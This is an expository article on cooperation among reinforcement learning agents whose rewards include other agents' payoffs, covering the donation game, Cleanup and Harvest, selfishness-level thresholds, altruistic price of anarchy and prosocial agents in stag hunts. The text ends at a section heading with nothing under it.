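# Cooperation among learning agents whose rewards count the payoffs of others

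## Social dilemmas, learning agents and rewards that count others

A social dilemma is a game in which each player can gain by acting against the interest of the group. Fishing crews that share one stock face such a dilemma, as do farmers who share an irrigation channel that someone has to maintain. Computer scientists meet the same problem when they train several artificial agents in one environment and give each its own reward. The agents often settle on behaviour that leaves them all worse off than they could have been.

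One remedy is to add to an agent's reward a term that rises when the other agents do well, so that the agent learns partly from what happens to them. How well this works depends on the term's weight, which other agents the agent meets while learning, and the score the designer uses to decide which agents to keep.

### The donation game

The simplest dilemma has two players who make one decision each. A player who cooperates pays a cost c, and the partner receives a benefit b, where b is greater than c. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. This is the donation game, a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs are as follows, the row player's first:

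| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

These numbers are material payoffs, which are what the game itself gives an agent before anyone adds a term to its reward. Social welfare is the sum of all players' material payoffs. Here it is 4 if both cooperate, 2 if one does and 0 if neither does, so mutual cooperation is socially efficient, meaning that it reaches the highest social welfare the game allows. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) points out that welfare is proportional to cooperation, since the average payoff is (b − c) times the share of cooperative moves.

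A single player, however, always earns 1 more by defecting, because it avoids the cost of cooperating and its move doesn't affect what the partner gives. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the partner defects, defecting earns 0 and cooperating earns −1.

A learning agent can learn to defect without any such reasoning. Suppose it cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q. Its expected payoff is 3q − p, and it controls only p. Let both start at 0.5, where each earns 1 on average. After enough rounds, defecting has given the first agent a higher average payoff than cooperating, so its learning algorithm lowers p to 0.4, which raises its expected payoff to 1.1. The partner's algorithm then lowers q to 0.4, and each earns 0.8. Each further step of this size raises the adjusting agent's payoff by 0.1 and lowers the other's by 0.3. The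 process stops when neither cooperates and both earn nothing.

Defectors also earn more than cooperators in larger populations. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) gives the average payoff of a cooperator minus that of a defector when N players meet at random as −(c + b/(N − 1)). For ten players and the payoffs above, that is about −1.33. The difference does not depend on the number of cooperators, so there is no critical mass beyond which cooperators earn more than defectors.

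Learning algorithms mostly behave as this predicts. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), learners that followed only the gradient of their own payoff ended up defecting on each other in the prisoner's dilemma, although each could base its move on a simulation of the other. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and usually takes the action with the higher estimate, can be an exception. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that two such learners in the one-shot donation game can settle into either full defection or a mixture with some cooperation.

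The mixture arises because a Q-learner updates its estimate for an action only when it takes that action. While both agents mostly cooperate, they seldom try defection and are slow to register that it pays more. Once they switch, the estimate for defection falls quickly, the outdated estimate for cooperation stays high, and they switch back. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) likewise reports high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection between two Q-learners, depending on how fast they learn and how much they count future rewards. The drift to defection is thus a strong tendency of selfish learning, with exceptions that a change of settings can remove. ("Selfish" means only that an agent's reward contains no payoff except its own.)

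### Agents that learn separately

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that links observations to actions. The algorithm adjusts this policy to increase the total reward over time, usually giving later rewards somewhat less weight. The standard extension to several agents is a Markov game, in which the next state depends on everyone's actions and each agent has its own reward function.

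The most direct way to train agents in such a game is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that the environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too, and that an independent learner takes no account of how its own changes will alter what the others learn. However, the approach needs no central controller, and it remains a common baseline. An agent whose reward counts the payoffs of others can still be an independent learner, because independence means only that each agent does its own updating, whatever its reward contains.

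In a game with many steps, cooperation is a course of behaviour rather than the single move it is in the donation game, so an agent must learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, define a dilemma for this setting by sorting policies into cooperative and defecting ones and comparing their average payoffs. Universal cooperation must yield more than universal defection and more than being the only cooperator among defectors. There must also be at least one temptation to defect, either greed (exploiting cooperators yields more than joining them) or fear (defecting among defectors yields more than cooperating among them). The donation game has both, since defecting against a cooperator yields 3 rather than 2, and defecting against a defector yields 0 rather than −1.

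### Cleanup and Harvest

Two games from the same paper have become standard tests. In both, five agents move about a grid for 1,000 steps, and each sees only the 15 by 15 cells around itself. Eating an apple earns a reward of 1. An agent can also punish others by firing a beam, which reduces its own reward by 1 and that of any agent it hits by 50.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field watered by a river some distance away. Waste enters the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the water. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, and above a threshold none grow at all. Each episode begins with the river just past that threshold, so no agent can eat until one of them cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and it keeps an agent away from the field while others eat. Each agent does best if it stays among the apples while the rest clean, but if they all stay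 there, none of them gets any reward.

In Harvest, which has no river, whether an apple grows back depends on how many apples remain within a distance of 2. An empty spot regrows with probability 0.05 per step (once in 20 steps on average) if there are three or more apples nearby, 0.02 if there are two, and 0.005 (once in 200 steps) if there is one. With none, the probability is zero, so a patch that agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. An agent gains at once from taking the last apples in a patch, but the whole group bears the loss later. Harvest is therefore a commons dilemma, in which cooperating means holding back rather than doing unrewarded work, as it does in Cleanup, a public goods dilemma.

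To check that both games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues trained some agents under restrictions that forced them to cooperate or defect and compared what each type earned. In Harvest, for instance, they stopped some agents from gathering where apples were sparse. Their ordinary selfish learners failed to reach good group outcomes in either game.

Newer algorithms have produced the same result. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained independent learners with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, and found that selfish agents rarely cleaned in five-player Cleanup. In a smaller game, Escape Room, selfish agents never learned to pull the lever that opens a door. Pulling it costs an agent 1, and if enough agents pull it together, the door opens and pays 10 to each agent standing at it. Five agents could earn 17 in total, with three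 at the lever and two at the door.

The dilemma in Cleanup is less stark, because an agent that cleans can walk back and eat some of the resulting apples. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, ran it with two selfish agents. In all ten runs, one agent became the cleaner and the other a free rider. The agents therefore provided some of the public good even though neither one's reward counted the other's payoff, but the pair collected only 0.12 apples per step, compared with 0.31 for the best method tested.

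Social welfare is a sum, so it does not measure how payoffs are distributed among agents. In the efficient outcome of Escape Room, three agents lose 1 each while two gain 10 each. This inequality persists across episodes unless the agents take turns.

### The other-regarding reward term

An other-regarding reward term is a part of an agent's training reward that depends on the material payoffs of other agents. Its basic form is

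reward of agent i = payoff of i + w × (sum of the payoffs of all other agents).

In an agent's reward, w is the weight on other agents' payoffs. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, and at w = 1 its reward counts everyone's payoffs equally.

With w = 0.5 in the donation game, cooperating with a cooperator yields a reward of 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and defecting yields 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5. Against a defector, cooperating yields −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, and defecting yields 0. Cooperation brings the higher reward in both cases, so the algorithm that lowered p before now raises it, even though the material payoffs are the same. With w = 0.1, the other agent's payoff has too little weight to make cooperation more rewarding. Defecting on a cooperator still yields 2.9, compared with 2.2 for cooperating.

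Published studies write the term in different ways, so their weights are hard to compare directly. Multiplying an agent's whole reward by a positive constant does not change its best policy, so the common linear versions all convert to w. In the table, N is the number of agents.

| Training reward | Equivalent w |
|---|---|
| own payoff + α × average of the others | α / (N − 1) |
| α × own payoff + (1 − α) × the other's payoff, two players | (1 − α) / α |
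| cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × average of the others | tan φ / (N − 1) |
| (1 − β) × own payoff + β × average of the whole group | β / (N(1 − β) + β) |

When a study uses the average of the others' payoffs rather than the sum, a fixed α puts less weight on each other agent as the group grows. An agent that gives the others' average the same weight as its own payoff has w = 1 in a two-player game but w = 0.25 in a group of five.

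In games with many steps, agents receive rewards at different times, so comparing their rewards at a single step is a poor guide to how their payoffs compare overall. Hughes and colleagues and Mohamed and colleagues therefore replace each agent's momentary reward with a running total in which older rewards fade. Inequity aversion, a term that penalises gaps between payoffs, also uses these running totals.

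An agent can learn from a reward that counts the payoffs of others only if something reports or estimates those payoffs. A simulator supplies them directly, but Mohamed and colleagues point out that rival manufacturers of self-driving cars would have no reason to disclose their cars' payoffs.

### Team rewards, gifts and selfish cooperation

A common team reward gives every agent the same number, for example the total payoff of the group. The formula above produces this number only when w = 1. When w is smaller, an agent's own payoff counts for more, and its reward reflects its own actions more closely.

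That difference affects learning because, when all agents receive the same reward, an agent cannot tell whether its own action or a teammate's produced it. Some agents may then stop contributing while the others' work keeps the reward high, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Wei and colleagues trained two Cleanup agents on the group's average reward and got 0.18 apples per step. This was better than the selfish pair, but in every run one agent cleaned and the other never did. Putting a smaller weight on others' rewards reduces this difficulty but does not remove it. Wei and colleagues list it among the limits of their own method, since the rewards of agents that a learner hardly affects add noise and slow its learning.

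Gifting leaves agents selfish but lets them hand over part of their reward. One agent loses what the others gain, so the total stays the same. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) prove in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that in a game played once, a selfish agent always does better by giving nothing, and that gifting creates no new stable outcome in which each player commits to a single action. Mutual defection therefore remains the only such outcome of the one-shot donation game. Gifts can still help during training in games that already have a good stable outcome that is risky to aim for. An other-regarding term transfers nothing. When a partner receives 3, the agent's training reward rises by 3w, but its material payoff does not change.

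Designers can shape rewards in many other ways. They could give Cleanup agents a bonus for each piece of waste removed, but then they must know in advance what cooperation looks like in that game. Du and colleagues also describe a method that rewards agents for influencing what others do. Neither reward includes the other agents' payoffs, so neither counts as other-regarding here.

Cooperative behaviour does not prove that an agent's reward counts anyone else's payoff, so one has to look at the reward that trained it. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) studies agents that take into account how their partners learn. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents first learned to extort ordinary independent learners. When they met one another, they began to cooperate instead, although their rewards included no term for a partner's payoff. The result depended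 on the mix of partners, since a group of only learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection.

### Training reward and fitness

Adding the term raises two separate questions: how agents behave once they have it, and whether it lasts if someone copies the highest-scoring agents and discards the rest. This score, called fitness, is usually the material payoff alone.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, built a system that runs both processes at once. Fifty agents play Cleanup or Harvest in groups of five. On the fast timescale, each agent learns from its payoff plus an added term, which a small neural network computes from the rewards of all five players. On the slow timescale, the system applies population-based training, which copies the settings of the agents with the highest fitness and alters them slightly. In the basic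 version, an agent's fitness is a moving average of the apples it collected minus its losses from the beam, and doesn't include the added term.

In the donation game, an agent's training reward and its fitness can differ sharply. An agent with w = 0.5 that cooperates with a selfish defector receives a training reward of 0.5. Defecting would have given it 0, so learning reinforces cooperation. But selection among agents depends on fitness, and the encounter gives the cooperator a fitness of −1 and the defector a fitness of 3.

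A term can therefore produce full cooperation while every agent has it and still disappear once selfish agents enter the population. A term may also persist without producing any cooperation, because an agent with w = 0.1 defects just as a selfish agent does and earns the same payoffs, so selection favors neither.

Three mechanisms can protect a reward term that does change behaviour. One is assortment, in which agents meet partners of their own kind more often than under random matching, and r stands for the extra chance of such a meeting. Cooperators then receive more of the benefits that other cooperators give, and Hamilton's rule, from evolutionary biology, gives the amount of assortment needed.

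Under reciprocity, whether an agent cooperates depends on how its partner has previously treated it or others. An agent that defects can therefore lose more in later benefits than it gains at the time.

Group-level selection keeps or discards a trait based on the total result of the group that carries it. Wang and colleagues applied it by giving all five players in an episode the same reward network and scoring that network on their combined return.

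## How much weight on others makes the efficient outcome stable

In the donation game, an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating loses c and gives its partner b, whatever the partner does. If the agent's reward puts weight w on the partner's payoff, the switch changes that reward by wb − c. Cooperating is therefore better when w is greater than c/b, which is 1/3 with b = 3 and c = 1. Below 1/3 defecting is better, and at exactly 1/3 the two moves give the same reward. Hamilton's rule sets the same threshold for assortment.

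The calculation extends to other games. Suppose all agents are at the socially efficient outcome and one of them could change its action. Let g be that agent's gain from the change and L the combined loss of the others. The change raises the agent's reward only if g is greater than wL, so the outcome is stable when w is at least g/L for every agent and every change that would benefit it. This ratio cannot exceed 1, because if g were greater than L, the change would raise social welfare and the original outcome would not have been efficient.

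A weight of 1 is thus always enough to make the efficient outcome stable. It is still useful to find lower weights that work, because an agent with w = 1 learns from a team reward, which makes it harder to tell what effect its own actions had.

### The selfishness level

An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) use this idea to measure social dilemmas. They add a share α of social welfare to every player's payoff and define the game's selfishness level as the smallest α at which a socially efficient outcome becomes a Nash equilibrium.

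Social welfare already contains the player's own payoff, so the modified reward is (1 + α) × own payoff + α × (sum of the others' payoffs). Dividing by 1 + α leaves the best action unchanged and gives

w = α / (1 + α).

A selfishness level of 1 corresponds to w = 0.5, and an infinite level corresponds to w = 1. The donation game has a selfishness level of c/(b − c) = 0.5, which corresponds to the w = 1/3 found above. Adding a constant to all payoffs, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the level, which is convenient for learning agents because the scale of a training reward is often arbitrary.

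In a public goods game, each of n players decides how much of a budget to put into a common fund. An organiser multiplies the fund by m and divides the result equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. With five players and a multiplier of 2, a player who withholds one unit keeps it but loses a return of 0.4, for a net gain of 0.6. The other four lose 0.4 each, or 1.6 in total. The threshold is therefore w = 0.6/1.6 = 0.375. Apt and Schäfer's formula for this game, (1 − m/n)/(m − 1), gives α = 0.6, which converts to the same weight.

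An agent that weighted the others' average payoff equally with its own (w = 0.25 here) would still withhold its money. To contribute, it would have to give their average 1.5 times the weight of its own payoff.

Larger groups may need more or less weight on others, depending on how the total benefit of cooperating changes with group size. In the public goods game with the multiplier fixed at 2, the threshold rises from 0.375 for five players to about 0.495 for a hundred, and approaches 0.5 as the group grows. It rises because each player's return on its own contribution shrinks while the total return to the group stays the same. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Apt and Schäfer study, however, a cooperator pays c once and gives b to every other player, so the threshold is c/(b(n − 1)). When b = 3c, it falls from 1/3 for two players to 1/12 for five.

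### When only full weight is enough

In both games, the ratio of a player's gain to the others' loss is the same however much the player withholds. The ratio varies in Cournot competition, where sellers of the same product each choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. If two sellers have no costs and the price is 1 minus total output, their joint profit is highest, at 0.25, when they produce 0.5 in total, for example 0.25 each.

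If one seller produces 0.01 more, its own profit rises by 0.0024 and the other's falls by 0.0025, so a weight of 0.96 is needed to deter it. If it produces only 0.001 more, its profit rises by 0.000249 and the other's falls by 0.00025, so the necessary weight is 0.996. The necessary weight approaches 1 as the increase gets smaller. This is because an increase of e above the best total output lowers joint profit by only e², while the profit that moves from one seller to the other is roughly proportional to e. For small increases, the gain and the loss are therefore almost equal.

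Apt and Schäfer use this reasoning to prove that the selfishness level of Cournot competition is infinite for any number of sellers. The same holds for their model of the tragedy of the commons, in which each player takes a fraction of a shared resource and each unit is worth less as the group takes more. Price competition between two sellers also has an infinite selfishness level, because a seller who slightly undercuts the other takes the whole market while joint profit hardly falls. In all three games, only w = 1 makes the efficient outcome exactly stable.

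Even though the selfishness level is infinite, sellers who put some weight on each other's profit can come close to the efficient outcome. With weight w, each of the two sellers produces 1/(3 + w) in equilibrium, and their joint profit is 2(1 + w)/(3 + w)². Selfish sellers earn 0.222 together. At w = 0.5 they earn 0.245, which closes about four fifths of the gap to the efficient total of 0.25. The selfishness level doesn't reflect this improvement because it depends only on whether the outcome is exactly efficient.

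The result also depends on the sellers being able to change their output by arbitrarily small amounts. If they could choose output only in steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.96 would be enough to keep them at 0.25 each. More generally, Apt and Schäfer show that a game with finitely many actions and a single efficient outcome always has a finite selfishness level, so some weight below 1 is enough.

### Whose payoffs the term counts

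Social welfare in these calculations is the sum of the sellers' profits. The buyers are not players, so their losses from a higher price do not enter it. Economists measure what buyers gain by consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. In this market it equals half the square of total output. Adding it to joint profit gives the total surplus:

| w | Total output | Price | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
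|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0.245 | 0.163 | 0.408 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

As w rises from 0 to 1, the sellers gain 0.028 and the buyers lose 0.097. Sellers that give full weight to each other's profits behave like a cartel, restricting output to keep the price up. This outcome is efficient for the two sellers, but it leaves buyers and sellers as a whole worse off than when the sellers are selfish.

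If each seller's reward also counted consumer surplus with a weight of 1, the reward would equal total surplus. The sellers would then expand output until the price fell to their cost of zero, maximizing total surplus at 0.5. So a higher weight on other agents' payoffs is an improvement only if the agents' actions do not harm anyone whose payoff the reward leaves out. Cleanup and Harvest meet this condition because only the agents are affected, but a market also has consumers.

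### Best and worst equilibria

A game can have several equilibria, and the selfishness level requires only that one of them be efficient. In Apt and Schäfer's simplest example, two players earn 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. The selfishness level is 0 because both choosing A is already an equilibrium. Both choosing B is also an equilibrium, and no weight on the other player's payoff removes it, since a player who switches to A alone changes nobody's payoff.

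The traveller's dilemma is a less obvious case. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. Selfish players gain by undercutting each other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. When w is at least 1/3, both naming 100 is also an equilibrium. Both naming 2 remains an equilibrium for any w up to 1, because a player who alone names a higher number loses 2 while the other gains 2, which does not raise the first player's reward.

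Computer scientists describe the two ends of this range with two ratios. In games where players minimise their costs, the price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. A value of 1 means full efficiency. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies how both ratios change when every player minimises (1 − α) × own cost + α × total cost. This equals own cost + α × (sum of the others' costs), so their α is the same as w.

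One of their main cases is the linear congestion game. Each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each resource grows linearly with the number of users. Over all such games, the highest possible price of anarchy is

(5 + 4w) / (2 + w),

which rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 at w = 1. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues had first derived this formula, and Chen and colleagues gave a simple three-player game that reaches it exactly. For the best equilibrium they proved an upper bound of 2/(1 + w), which falls from 2 to 1.

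The table compares these figures with those for two other kinds of game. In cost-sharing games, players choose facilities, and the users of each facility split its cost equally. In the single-resource game, each player picks one resource from the same list, and all the resources have linear delays.

| Game | Equilibrium | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion | worst | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
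| Linear congestion | best, upper bound | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Cost sharing, 10 players | worst | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| Cost sharing, 10 players | best, upper bound | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1 |
| Single resource, fixed choices | worst | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Single resource, random choices allowed | worst | at least 2 | at least 2 | at least 2 |

For n players who share costs, the worst case is n/(1 − w). A two-player example shows why it grows with w. Two firms can share a server that costs 4 or one that costs 1, and they currently share the expensive one, paying 2 each. A firm that moves to the cheap server alone pays 1, a gain of 1, but the other firm must then pay the full 4, a loss of 2. A selfish firm moves. The other firm then follows, because sharing the cheap server costs it 0.5 instead of 4, and the total cost falls from 4 to 1. If w is above 0.5, the weighted loss exceeds the gain, so neither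 firm moves first and both stay with the expensive server.

Weight on others keeps the bad outcome in place here because the total cost has to rise before it can fall. One firm's move raises it from 4 to 5, and only the second move lowers it to 1. An agent with a high weight on others avoids any change that raises the total while the others stay where they are, even if that change is the first step towards a better outcome. At w = 1, this can keep the firms on a server of any price, so the worst case has no limit.

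Weight on others can keep drivers in an inefficient outcome in the same way. In a whole-number version of Chen and colleagues' three-player game, each driver has a short route and a long one that passes over roads the other drivers need. The total delay is 42 when all three take the long routes and 15 when all take the short ones. The first driver to switch to a short route reduces their own delay by 1 but adds 2 to the others' combined delay, so a driver who puts a weight above 0.5 on the others' delay again won't switch first. If selfish drivers switch one after another, the total goes from 42 to 43, then to 34 and finally to 15.

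This obstacle does not arise in the single-resource game as long as each player settles on one resource. At w = 1, every such equilibrium is efficient, so in any inefficient arrangement some player can lower the total by moving alone. The worst case therefore improves with altruism, as 4/(3 + w). But equilibria in which players choose at random do not improve. Suppose ten players each pick one of ten identical resources at random. Their expected total delay is 19, compared with 10 if they spread out evenly. A player who settles on one resource while the others keep choosing at random changes neither its own expected delay nor the total, so it has no reason to settle, whatever the weight.

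These are worst cases over whole classes of games, so they do not imply that a typical traffic network gets worse as drivers give each other more weight. For the best equilibrium, the bound of 2/(1 + w) does not establish any improvement at small weights. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) gives the exact price of stability for selfish players in linear congestion games as 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.58, and the bound drops below that figure only when w exceeds about 0.27.

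The effect of altruism also depends on the number of players. Bilò notes that Po-An Chen and David Kempe studied traffic with infinitely many drivers, each adding a negligible amount, and found that the price of anarchy falls as altruism rises. The three-driver deadlock, by contrast, depends on each driver being a large part of the traffic.

Bilò lets each player give different weights to different players' costs, but none higher than the weight on its own, and proves that the worst case in linear congestion games is then exactly 17/3, or about 5.67. This can happen even when every weight is 0 or 1, so that players count some of the others fully and ignore the rest. The worst case is 3 when players count everyone fully, so this kind of partial altruism can lead to a worse outcome than either selfishness or equal weights. If a player can weight another's cost above its own, the worst case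 has no limit.

Learning agents may never settle into an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues show that, for the congestion and cost-sharing games, the same worst-case limits still apply to the average cost over time if each agent eventually does at least as well, by its own modified reward, as it would have done by always taking its best single action.

### Thresholds in games played by trained agents

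One way to rule out bad equilibria is to require that cooperating be each agent's best choice whatever the others do. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses this stricter condition. Each agent agrees to keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level of a game is the largest s at which cooperation remains every agent's best choice.

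Reward exchange moves actual payoffs between agents, as gifting does, but it creates the same incentives as an other-regarding term. With n agents the conversion is

w = (1 − s) / ((n − 1)s).

Willis and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma has the same incentives as the running example, since a player gains 1 by defecting and gives its partner 3 by cooperating. Its self-interest level is 3/4, which again converts to w = 1/3. The stricter condition makes no difference in this game because a player's move has the same effect whatever its partner does. It matters in the stag hunt, where cooperating gives the highest payoff if the partner cooperates too but is risky because the partner might not. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the stag hunt even for selfish players, but in their version w must reach 0.5 to make cooperating the best choice whatever the partner does.

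In a three-player game where each cooperator helps only the next player in a circle, agents that must exchange rewards equally with everyone can keep up to 3/5 of their own rewards and still have reason to cooperate. If they can choose who receives the rest, they can keep up to 3/4, because each agent needs a stake only in the payoff of the player it affects. Adding that player's payoff to the agent's own reward with a weight of 1/3 is therefore enough.

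Such thresholds can be calculated from a payoff table, but Cleanup and Harvest have far too many policies to list in one. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated the self-interest level by training agents. They used the seven-agent versions of both games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments, and trained a separate network for each agent with PPO.

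The researchers first trained agents on selfish rewards, starting with a single agent and adding others one at a time until there were seven. In Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing, but groups of five or more stripped the patches bare. The researchers then raised the weight on others in steps and continued training the same agents at each step. They chose selfish agents as a hard starting point. If agents that have already learned to behave selfishly change their behavior at some weight, their selfish behavior is probably no longer an equilibrium at that weight.

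Cooperation in these games is a matter of degree. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with a public goods game in which contributions beyond a certain amount bring a lower return. With five players and a multiplier of 3 up to that amount and 1.5 beyond it, agents contribute nothing when w is below 0.17, only that amount when w is between 0.17 and 0.58, and everything when w is above 0.58. Because a simple count of cooperators would not capture these differences in degree, they compared total rewards for the trained agents. The self-interest level was the largest share s at which the total was not statistically worse than the best they had measured. The table gives the average total reward per episode near the threshold, with their shares converted to w.

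| w | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.75 | – | 4,313 |

In Harvest the total nearly doubles between w = 0.33 and w = 0.4, so the threshold lies between them, and the agents can keep about 29 per cent of their own rewards. In Cleanup the threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.5, and the agents can keep about 25 per cent. These weights are substantial because each agent counts six others. At w = 0.4 the average payoff of the others matters 2.4 times as much to an agent as its own.

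The Harvest figure is more certain than the Cleanup figure. Results in Cleanup improve more gradually, and the figure depends on the choice of significance cut-off. The researchers used a cut-off of 0.1 and rejected w = 0.4 because its total was worse than the best with a p-value of 0.06. At the more common cut-off of 0.05, w = 0.4 would have passed. Each average comes from only five training runs, and the totals in Cleanup varied by several hundred between runs.

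The agents also fell short of the highest welfare that the games allow. One agent alone in Harvest collected more apples than seven agents did together at any weight. At w = 1, all seven would have received a higher reward if one had harvested as the lone agent did and the other six had stayed in an empty corner. The measured threshold is therefore the weight at which separately trained agents do about as well as they can with this method, which is a lower standard than social efficiency.

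A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Five agents can eat several kinds of mushroom, including red ones, which pay 1 to the eater, and green ones, which pay 2 split among everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent does better for itself by eating green ones, because it receives a share of the reward when others eat the new ones that grow. Because this benefit arrives many steps later, selfish agents that started in the full group failed to learn this. They ate almost only red mushrooms and earned little, as in a typical dilemma. When the researchers added agents one at a time, selfish agents did learn to eat green mushrooms, and putting weight on others' rewards then slightly lowered the total reward.

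The threshold also depends on where training starts. Willis and colleagues ran a second test with agents that had first learned Harvest or Cleanup without other agents. These agents did not learn to cooperate with selfish rewards. They did with weights slightly below the measured thresholds, though more slowly, which suggests that leaving an established selfish pattern takes more weight than avoiding it. In both games, agents trained at the threshold collected more than agents trained with w = 1. The researchers suggest this may be because a team reward is harder to learn from.

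## What trained agents do when the term is built in

Giving enough weight to others' payoffs makes the efficient outcome stable, but agents that start by acting randomly still have to reach it. In the stag hunt they can fail to do so, although the efficient outcome is already stable for selfish agents. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and each earns 4 if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone earns 0, while hunting hare earns 3 whatever the other does. Social welfare is therefore 8 if both hunt stag and 6 if both hunt hare.

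Neither hunter gains by leaving a joint stag hunt, since hare pays only 3. But a selfish agent that expects its partner to hunt stag with probability p expects 4p from hunting stag, so it does so only if p is at least 0.75. Weight on the partner's payoff lowers this requirement. If the partner hunts stag, choosing stag over hare gains the agent 1 and the partner 4. If the partner hunts hare, it costs the agent 3 and leaves the partner's payoff unchanged. Hunting stag therefore brings at least as high an expected reward when

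p ≥ 3 / (4(1 + w)).

The belief needed falls from 0.75 at w = 0 to 0.5 at w = 0.5 and 0.375 at w = 1.

Joint hare hunting nevertheless remains stable at any weight, because a hunter who switches alone loses 3 and doesn't help the partner. Weight on others can remove this outcome only if the switch leaves the partner better off. Suppose two hare hunters got in each other's way and earned 1 each, while a lone hare hunter still earned 3. A hunter who went after the stag alone would then lose 1 and the partner would gain 2, so a weight of 0.5 would be enough.

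### One prosocial agent

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied what happens when a designer controls only one of the two agents. In their model, each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt stag, takes the best action given that belief, and adjusts the belief towards what it observes. Hunting stag is the best action when the belief is above the agent's threshold. If both agents start above their thresholds, each sees the other hunt stag and becomes more confident. If both start below, they settle on hare. If only one starts above, the outcome depends on the learning rule.

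The chances below are for the payoffs above, with every starting belief between 0 and 1 equally likely. A prosocial agent here has w = 1.

| | Certain to reach stag | Depends on the learning rule | Certain to reach hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| One prosocial | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| Both prosocial | 39% | 47% | 14% |

Making one agent prosocial halves the share of starting points from which both agents must end up hunting hare. The prosocial agent may also get a higher reward itself, because hunting stag together gives it 4 instead of 3. Both agents prefer the stable outcome in which they hunt stag to the one in which they hunt hare, so a partner that learns to hunt stag has no reason to switch back.

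Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained agents with policy gradients, a method that makes actions more likely when they have brought high rewards. The reward was 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and the researchers varied the penalty for hunting alone. Having one prosocial agent raised the chance of joint hunting almost as much as having two, but neither guaranteed that the agents would hunt together.

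Making a single agent prosocial helped less reliably in groups of five. It greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt when that agent was at the centre and the other four played only with it, but it had little effect when everyone played with everyone else. Even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly in a weak-link game, where each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5, gives up some reward for it, and receives a multiple of the group's lowest effort. If all five are at the same level, an agent that raises its effort alone reduces its own reward without benefiting anyone, so counting the others' rewards gives it no reason to start.

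In games with many steps, agents must also discover the cooperative action. In one grid game, also called Harvest but unrelated to the apple game, picking a young plant gives a reward of 1 to the agent that picks it, and picking a mature plant gives both agents a reward of 2. Having one prosocial agent helped. Agents that move randomly often reach mature plants, and once one agent waits for plants to mature, the other easily learns to wait too.

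A single prosocial agent made little difference in a grid version of the stag hunt. Each agent gained 5 points when they caught the stag together, but an agent that met it alone lost points, and the stag moved towards the nearer agent. Early in training, when agents moved at random, the chased agent usually met the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learned to keep away. Two prosocial agents did better, since each also lost reward when the stag hurt its partner. When the stag ran away instead, agents never learned to hunt it, because they were unlikely to step on it at the same moment by chance.

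Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly considered weights of 1 or less. At those weights, an agent gives up some of its own payoff only if the total payoff rises. With a higher weight, it might give up 2 so that its partner gains 1.

### Aversion to being ahead or behind

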